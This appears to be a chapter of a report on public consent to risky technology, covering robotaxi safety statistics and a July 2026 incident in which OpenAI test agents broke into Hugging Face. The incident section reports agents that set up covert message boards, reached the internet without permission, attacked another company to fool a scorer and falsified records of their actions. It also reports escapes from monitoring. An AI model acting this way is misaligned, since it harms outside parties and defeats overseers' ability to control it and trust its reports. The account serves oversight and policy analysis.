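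Waymo did the calculation itself. Its method follows earlier work such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), whose seven authors all worked for the company. That paper takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, so outsiders can count the same crashes. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which the crash reports do not give, and a choice of which human drivers to compare with. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, while a robotaxi company must report them, so a simple comparison would be unfair to Waymo. Comparing city taxis with drivers on all American roads could be unfair in either direction.

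The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Insurers have a reason to want the right answer because they lose money if they misjudge how often cars crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The 68 percent reduction is based on roughly 64 Waymo crashes, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 60 to 76 percent.

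The IIHS results are good evidence that Waymo's advantage is real, but the average conceals large differences between cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the crash rate was 76 percent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the overall result. San Franciscans deciding whether to accept the cars should care most about the figure for their own city. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more skeptical of the study and complained that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

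All these comparisons depend on companies reporting their crashes properly. Cruise's incomplete reports were the same kind that researchers use to measure safety. A count of crashes would still have included this crash, because Cruise did report that its car had hit a pedestrian. But a researcher studying what driverless cars do after a collision would have missed the most important fact about it.

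### How many miles are enough?

Injury crashes are common enough to compare. Deaths are so rare that even a perfect record proves little until it is very long.

If a car has a fixed chance p of a fatal failure on each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p were as high as 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So after n miles without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

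In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a driverless fleet would need

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

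The distance needed depends on the death rate used for comparison. At the 2024 national rate of about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, 250 million miles would be enough. If the roads that robotaxis use were half as deadly as the national average, the distance would double. Driverless Future, a blog, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrives at 291 million miles.

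Waymo's 271 million miles are very close to these figures, but its record includes deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault. But if researchers leave out deaths that were someone else's fault, they must also leave out such deaths from the human drivers' record, or the comparison will favor Waymo.

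Each death raises the number of miles required. With one death, for example, we look for the rate at which a fleet would have only a 5 percent chance of having one death or none. That works out at 4.74/n instead of 3/n. The same method gives these distances for a benchmark of 1.09:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a lower rate than human drivers | Deaths per 100 million miles in that record |
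|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 578 million | 0.35 |
| 5 | 964 million | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 0.64 |

A fleet with two deaths in 271 million miles would have a death rate about a third below the human one, but it would need more than twice as many miles to rule out chance as the explanation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) develops a method for records with up to ten fatal crashes and criticizes earlier models for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for such small counts. Showing an improvement of a particular size takes even more miles. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement.

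California let driverless cars carry passengers long before anyone could have shown that they killed fewer people than human drivers. This was not necessarily reckless. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that every developer has other reasons to think a car safe before putting it on the road, so we should ask how much the miles driven add to existing confidence. Injury crashes also provide evidence much sooner than deaths do. At the human rate implied by Waymo's figures, the 3/n rule would require less than a million miles without an injury crash. But using injuries to predict deaths assumes that a car that avoids ordinary crashes also avoids the rare fatal ones.

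The rule also assumes that p stays the same. Companies update their software and move into new cities, so some of the 271 million miles are evidence about an earlier version on different roads. This is a bigger problem for general-purpose AI, whose tasks vary far more than driving does.

Cruise shows how a good record can provide no evidence about the situation that turns out to matter. By the company's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian. The 3/n rule puts the rate of such injuries below about one in 1.7 million miles. But those miles never tested what a car would do with an injured person underneath it.

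### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Separately, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread widely. On November 11, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed the company's permit to keep them off California's freeways. The DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit on Route 101.

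Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, though its cars kept running on city streets. Freeway rides had been available in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted them, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

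The ban is consistent with the 82 percent figure. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving, and since most of its service areas had no freeway rides, freeways probably contributed a small share of the miles. It also counts only crashes with injuries, so it leaves out a car that enters a work zone and hits nobody. At freeway speed, with workers on the road, the next such mistake could kill someone, so the DMV was right to act before injuries appeared in the statistics.

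The restriction was also much narrower than the one on Cruise. Waymo could no longer drive on one kind of road but kept the rest of its business, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the limit will last until the company corrects the problems. Waymo's greater candor may explain the lighter treatment, but so may the fact that Cruise's car had seriously injured someone.

### Whether people trust the cars

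In its yearly surveys of American drivers, the motoring organization AAA found that 68 percent were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2023, 66 percent in early 2024 and 61 percent in early 2025. The Cruise crash happened between the first two surveys, but the share who were afraid did not rise. Trust may already have been too low to fall much further, as with banks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. In the 2025 survey, only 13 percent said they would trust a self-driving car.

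People who see the cars every day seem to view them more favorably. GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that about two-thirds of the city's voters supported robotaxis in July 2025, compared with fewer than half in 2023. GrowSF favors the technology, so its figures should be treated with some caution. Still, support rose in the city where the Cruise crash happened, even though people tend to generalize from one AI's failure to others. By then, residents had been able to watch another company's cars drive past without incident for nearly two years. Both polls predate the freeway ban.

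### The five conditions on the road

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the first condition, a relevant safety record. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, and an outside body has confirmed the general result. There is much less evidence about freeway driving and deaths.

Only some of the checkers are independent of the companies. IIHS does not depend on Waymo, but Waymo's own staff produced the largest study, and the CPUC left the investigation of Cruise to a law firm that Cruise had hired. Regulators can demand crash reports and video, but in 2023 the DMV, much like Japan's nuclear regulator at Hamaoka, did not know what to ask about. The DMV found out because Cruise had shown the same video to another agency, which supports having a company report to several bodies that share information.

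The DMV has strong power to stop the cars and has used it against both companies. But that power belongs to the state, and the CPUC approved the August 2023 expansion over the objections of San Francisco's officials. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to encounter a robotaxi, and their city government could not refuse on their behalf.

Disclosure is the weakest part. Cruise withheld the worst fact about its crash, and in 2026 the DMV itself took six days to announce the freeway ban it had imposed. Compensation worked better. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist, while the driver who had hit her first was a fugitive.

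## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and public opinion after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test and did not know about it. OpenAI had not needed anyone's permission to run the test, so there was no permit to revoke. Robotaxis, by contrast, are at least visible to the people who share a street with them, and the state can revoke the company's permit.

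### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. To see the most they could do, it ran them without some of the safeguards on its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

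Some of the tasks in the test were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read that a scoring program would also check how they got each answer, so they set out to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

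The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. That left little doubt that they were misaligned. The remaining questions were mostly about the company, such as how long the behavior had gone on and who had noticed it.

### How the public found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's network. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack only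 about a week after it happened.

On July 19 an alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own network, where the agents were still active. Staff linked this to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that it was responsible. This was fast compared with Chubu Electric, which took almost eleven months to tell the public about its earthquake data, and Cruise, which never volunteered the worst fact about its crash.

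OpenAI could have known about the problem much sooner. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team inadvertently erased the messages when it repaired the affected service. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Much as at Silicon Valley Bank, some people had seen the problem, but nobody with the authority to stop it had connected the warning signs.

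The first announcement left a lot out, and Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. In late July Hugging Face published a detailed account of the attack, and OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff disclosed that agents had been setting up message boards since May. OpenAI and METR each published a full report on August 26.

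METR's report also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer, partly by altering the records of what they had done. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and there is no sign that it knew better at the time. The correction matters to anyone who relies on tests of AI, because a model that can falsify its own records could undermine the investigation afterward as well as the test.

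An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about such failures only because companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them or could have required the companies to report them. This is mostly right, but Hugging Face is a partial exception. It found the intrusion without OpenAI's help and had its own reasons to tell its users, though it could not find out whose agents were responsible.

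Hugging Face's announcement also changed OpenAI's incentives, because silence was risky once the victim and law enforcement were looking for the culprit. OpenAI's admission is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do after a failure that nobody outside had noticed. In its favor, OpenAI went on to disclose the earlier message boards and its own missed warnings, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

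OpenAI said that the events had not affected its customers' data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to its own customers. Both statements can be true because they concern different companies' customers, but they could mislead a casual reader.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 30 a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk. A private investigation had already begun. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had reached an agreement with OpenAI the day before. They made three two-day visits to the company's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

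OpenAI set the period the reviewers could examine, June 26 to July 13, but almost all the records they saw dated from July 7 or later. They agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. They did not examine whether the episode was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and expanded the set to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also saw the contents of the main message board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the message board that week.

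The amount of text was itself a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working eight hours a day for six days could read about three transcripts of that length.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that they made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One reviewer described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, submitted under a harmless-looking label, without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators saw no outright lies from the reviewers, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

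The attackers had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different action or result from the real one. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, and it thinks large-scale tampering would have left other traces, but successful tampering would by its nature be hard to detect. METR had to worry about which results the company had left out, as the regulator did at Hamaoka, and also about whether the AI had altered the results METR was given.

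OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It let the investigators quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while their private version contained more than 100. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts.

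METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident, and they admit that this affected their decisions in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers cannot see what they would have written without this pressure.

### Access on the company's terms

Some critics argue that an investigation is not independent if the company decides who gets access, which dates they examine and what they may publish. Common Dreams reports that two of them, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses to testify under oath, and their testimony becomes part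 of the public record.

METR had itself asked for better access than it got. In late July it called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations into the root causes of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what it thought they would need:

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
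|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The most serious gap is the lack of outside access to the model, because without it nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the same behavior would return under slightly different conditions. After the incident, OpenAI had encrypted the model and shut out even its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also made the best evidence unavailable. An official investigator might have been able to arrange supervised access.

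An agency like the NTSB would remove the company's control over the dates, the questions and the redactions. But its investigators would probably still depend on the developer's staff, just as crash investigators rely on the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best. They would also face the same huge volume of transcripts. Air crash investigations often take a year or more, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that period. METR published 36 days after OpenAI's admission, which it could do only because OpenAI cooperated.

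The report's findings about the agents' conduct deserve a good deal of confidence because the investigators had no money at stake, saw most of the relevant records, and contradicted OpenAI's earlier account of the motive. The report provides no evidence on the questions OpenAI's terms excluded, including whether the company's remedies work.

Since the break-in, OpenAI has delayed its most advanced training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring what agents write as they reason. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR thought one of those guardrails would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

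In October METR published a separate test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Unlike the August investigation, it examined the safeguards themselves. METR found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and found that OpenAI had not been monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked the fixes.

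### California's lawsuit

State officials have powers that METR lacks. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed the company on September 30, and sued on November 16.

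Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable." The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a claim usually brought against someone who interferes with rights that a whole community shares, for example by polluting a river. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

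The most important allegation for outsiders, which Xinhua attributes to Bonta, is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also reports an allegation of more than 80 escapes.

California has not yet proved its case, and the gap between 27 and 80 incidents may be partly a matter of definition. An agent opening one forbidden web page and an agent taking over a server could both count as incidents, and a company might reasonably publish only the worse ones. But outsiders could not debate this before November because they did not know about the larger number. If the allegation is accurate, California used its power to compel answers to learn in weeks something that months of voluntary disclosure had not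 revealed.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked extensively and transparently since the incident to understand and address misaligned behavior, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

The first point is partly fair. METR's earlier study of four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models. This is a good reason to apply the same rules to all of them, but it does little to show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Because the problem is widespread, the attack looks more foreseeable.

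The fines might be small. California can seek $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing that METR's team used in six days. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. But as with Cruise, an order restricting what the company may do would probably matter more than a fine.

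### Whether trust collapsed

The incident looks like a good test of Slovic's asymmetry principle because it was a definite event with a named culprit, and later disclosures made it look worse. On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent had none, and 3 percent had a lot.

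Those figures are very low, but we can't tell whether they fell without answers to the same questions from before July. Quinnipiac did ask one question both before and after the break-in, which was whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its poll published on March 30.

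This is the best available evidence against a collapse, but it has limits. National polls often have a margin of error of about three points, which makes the difference between two of them uncertain by about four, so they could have missed a small shift. The question is also about AI in daily life rather than the companies, so someone could lose all faith in OpenAI's management and still give the same answer.

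Older polls suggest that distrust was already common. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The 15-point gap between this and Quinnipiac's 74 percent may not mean that distrust has grown, because Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders, and wording can easily make that much difference. Even if distrust did grow, it could have done so at any time in the two years between the polls.

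Pew has also asked Americans repeatedly, in identical words, whether they feel more concerned than excited about AI. The share who did rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Most of the increase therefore came at least three years before the break-in.

If trust did not fall much, it may have been because trust was already low, as confidence in banks was when Silicon Valley Bank failed. People who already think an operator is careless learn little from a failure, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation. Many people may also never have heard of Hugging Face, and the attack did not interrupt anything they use. Two months after the agents attacked the company on their own, Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous agents doing so.

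In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The interviews followed a series of public warnings about AI that month, including from people inside the industry, and the poll cannot separate the effect of those warnings from that of the break-in.

People's policy preferences are clearer. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of AI, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on 2,140 interviews in late September, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly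 and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities in both parties said too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

### Trust in the regulator

People agree more on wanting independent standards than on who should enforce them. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, slightly more than the share who lacked confidence in the companies. When Pew asked a differently worded question in early 2025, 47 percent did not trust their country to regulate AI effectively and 44 percent did. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because a new president had taken office between the two surveys.

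In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll that asked about parties instead of regulators, 39 percent said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Thirty-one percent approved of how President Trump was handling it. These answers partly reflect what people think of politicians generally. But a regulator that looked like the instrument of one party would start with the confidence of less than a quarter of the public, and could suffer the same fate as the vaccine committee. The word "independent" may account for much of Quinnipiac's 86 percent.

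People elsewhere often trust their own governments more. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and in India the figure was 89 percent. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to do so, but only 37 percent trusted the United States. Pew asked these questions more than a year before the break-in, so the answers can serve only as a baseline.

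The low figure for the United States matters because many of the most capable models come from there. A voter in Brazil or Germany may use an American model, or run a business that its agents could attack, but has no vote over the officials who oversee its developer. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, which hold work from people all over the world, but the authorities with the most power over OpenAI answered only to Americans.

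### A billion users

OpenAI said in late September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, but wide use does not show that people trust AI or that their complaints in polls are trivial. In a 2025 study with the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it.

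People can use AI they distrust because most uses require little trust. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can judge the food and stop using the chatbot if it's bad. They don't have to believe that the model is aligned, let alone that its developer tells the truth about accidents. Similarly, people keep insured deposits in banks they don't trust. Some people may also use AI because their employer requires it or their competitors use it.

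The number of people who use ChatGPT is almost no evidence of whether the public accepts the risk of an OpenAI agent escaping during a test. A defender of the companies could reply that what people do is better evidence than what they tell a pollster. This is often true of products. Someone who buys a car from the same company every five years probably likes its cars, whatever they say about its chief executive. But a choice reveals an attitude to a risk only if it affects the risk, and one person's decision to keep using ChatGPT or stop does not noticeably change the danger to themselves or anyone else.

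For the same reason, the billion users have not given the companies the authorization that Lazar's account requires. When they accepted the terms of service for a product, they were not asked whether OpenAI could test far more dangerous agents with weaker safeguards on computers that turned out to be connected to everyone else's.

### The five conditions when nothing has been deployed

Outsiders could not see how poor the safety record was. Agents had been breaking out of their restrictions since May, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed. The public had a long record of GPT models answering questions, but that record had little relevance to an unreleased model working for days on hacking tasks.

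METR's investigators had no financial stake in the result, but they wanted OpenAI and other companies to give them access again. Hugging Face was in some ways more independent, since it was the victim and controlled its own records. But it could see only its own side of the attack, and soon afterward it joined an OpenAI program that gives defenders special access to OpenAI's models. Access to OpenAI's side was very good for one week of the agents' conduct but poor for their training and the main model involved.

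No public body had the power to stop the test in advance, and none knew it was under way. OpenAI stopped the remaining runs itself after the July 19 alert. If California wins, a court could restrict the company, but only long after the harm. Several governments and companies have since proposed controls on the development of powerful AI, partly in response to such incidents.

OpenAI disclosed its responsibility quickly but released the details in stages, and California's figures suggest it may have left out most of the less prominent incidents. The help it announced for Hugging Face consisted of technical cooperation and access to its models. Hugging Face could presumably sue to recover its costs, but the owners of the five datasets would find it harder to put a price on their loss.

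The incident also exposes a gap in the conditions, which concern deployment. OpenAI had not deployed or sold this research model, or asked anyone to accept it. A product license, like California's permits for driverless cars, would not have applied. If a model can do serious harm while its developer is still testing what it can do, people outside the company need some protection from that testing too.

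## Proposals to give the public a say over deployment

Nobody outside OpenAI had a say in whether the July 2026 hacking test should run. Several proposals would give outsiders a say over powerful AI, but they differ in who would decide, what evidence they would see, and whether they could stop anything.

### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in." In the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and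 artists call for a prohibition*, the organizers complain that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent.

Because the ban covers development, it would apply to models that a company only tests or uses internally. It also puts the burden of proof on developers, so nobody may build such a system while outsiders cannot tell whether it is safe.

The Statement does not name anyone to impose the ban or judge when to lift it. This matters for buy-in because different ways of measuring buy-in can give different answers. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the organizers' polling found 64 percent agreement with their position and 5 percent support for the status quo. But in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, which also offered a slowdown as an option, only 30 percent chose a halt. The two polls asked about different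 systems almost a year apart, so they don't contradict each other. Still, a government could probably find a poll question that supported either lifting the ban or keeping it.

A referendum would set the question in advance and give people time to hear both sides, but it would need a threshold, because with 60 percent turnout and a 55 percent yes vote, only a third of the electorate would have agreed to superintelligence. A vote in the legislature would be simpler, but it may not reflect public opinion. Niigata's assembly endorsed a reactor restart three months after most residents had said in a survey that the conditions for it were not in place.

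Ideally, whoever measured public support would publish the question and the approval threshold years ahead, and require two favorable votes some time apart. Support for nuclear power rose with energy prices, and a single vote on superintelligence could similarly reflect a recession or an advertising campaign.

Public buy-in is also not evidence of safety, which is presumably why the Statement requires scientific consensus too. That condition may be impossible to meet with current methods, since experts disagree even about how to interpret misbehavior in staged tests. Critics can fairly say that the ban might then be permanent. Supporters can reply that it should last until someone can show that the technology is safe.

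In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a halt. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His belief that companies can build it safely should carry little weight with the ban's supporters, who do not want to depend on a developer's own judgment.

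OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have made a less drastic proposal. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each one. Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control." If they are right, the public would have a reason to refuse deployment even if it could verify alignment.

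### What current laws allow a regulator to stop

Elected governments could decide instead, and some have begun to legislate. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to involve any.

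The developer therefore decides, on evidence it gathers itself, and the state has no power to refuse. The duty to follow the framework still has some value, because a company that has publicly promised to hold back a dangerous model commits an offense if it breaks the promise. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

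New York came closer to a ban on unsafe releases. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature first passed, in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that developers would have judged the risk themselves, and that Governor Kathy Hochul still had the ban removed. Lawmakers had already dropped a requirement for outside audits. They also dropped protections for employees who report dangers, which the sponsor thought New York's labor law mostly provided. Such protections, which California's law includes, may matter more than the published reports, since the regulator at Hamaoka learned of the fraud from an insider.

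Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer can meet this license-like requirement without showing that its models are safe, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts.

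A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will oversee the law. The attorney general can sue to collect fines. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Hochul said the state could also require a "kill switch" for AI. With only its first full-time hire, the office could at first do little more than read what companies send it.

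The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers don't need official approval to release a model, but the European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

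| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator block a release for safety reasons? | No | No | Not through advance approval |
| Can it order a model withdrawn? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

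The heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The European fine grows with the company, so it might deter a very large one.

None of these laws would clearly have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack, so California did not require a release report for it. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential, and the public will see only anonymous totals of reported incidents once a year. The attack might not have counted as a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It could still have qualified under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe,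 which could have been disputed. The European law largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

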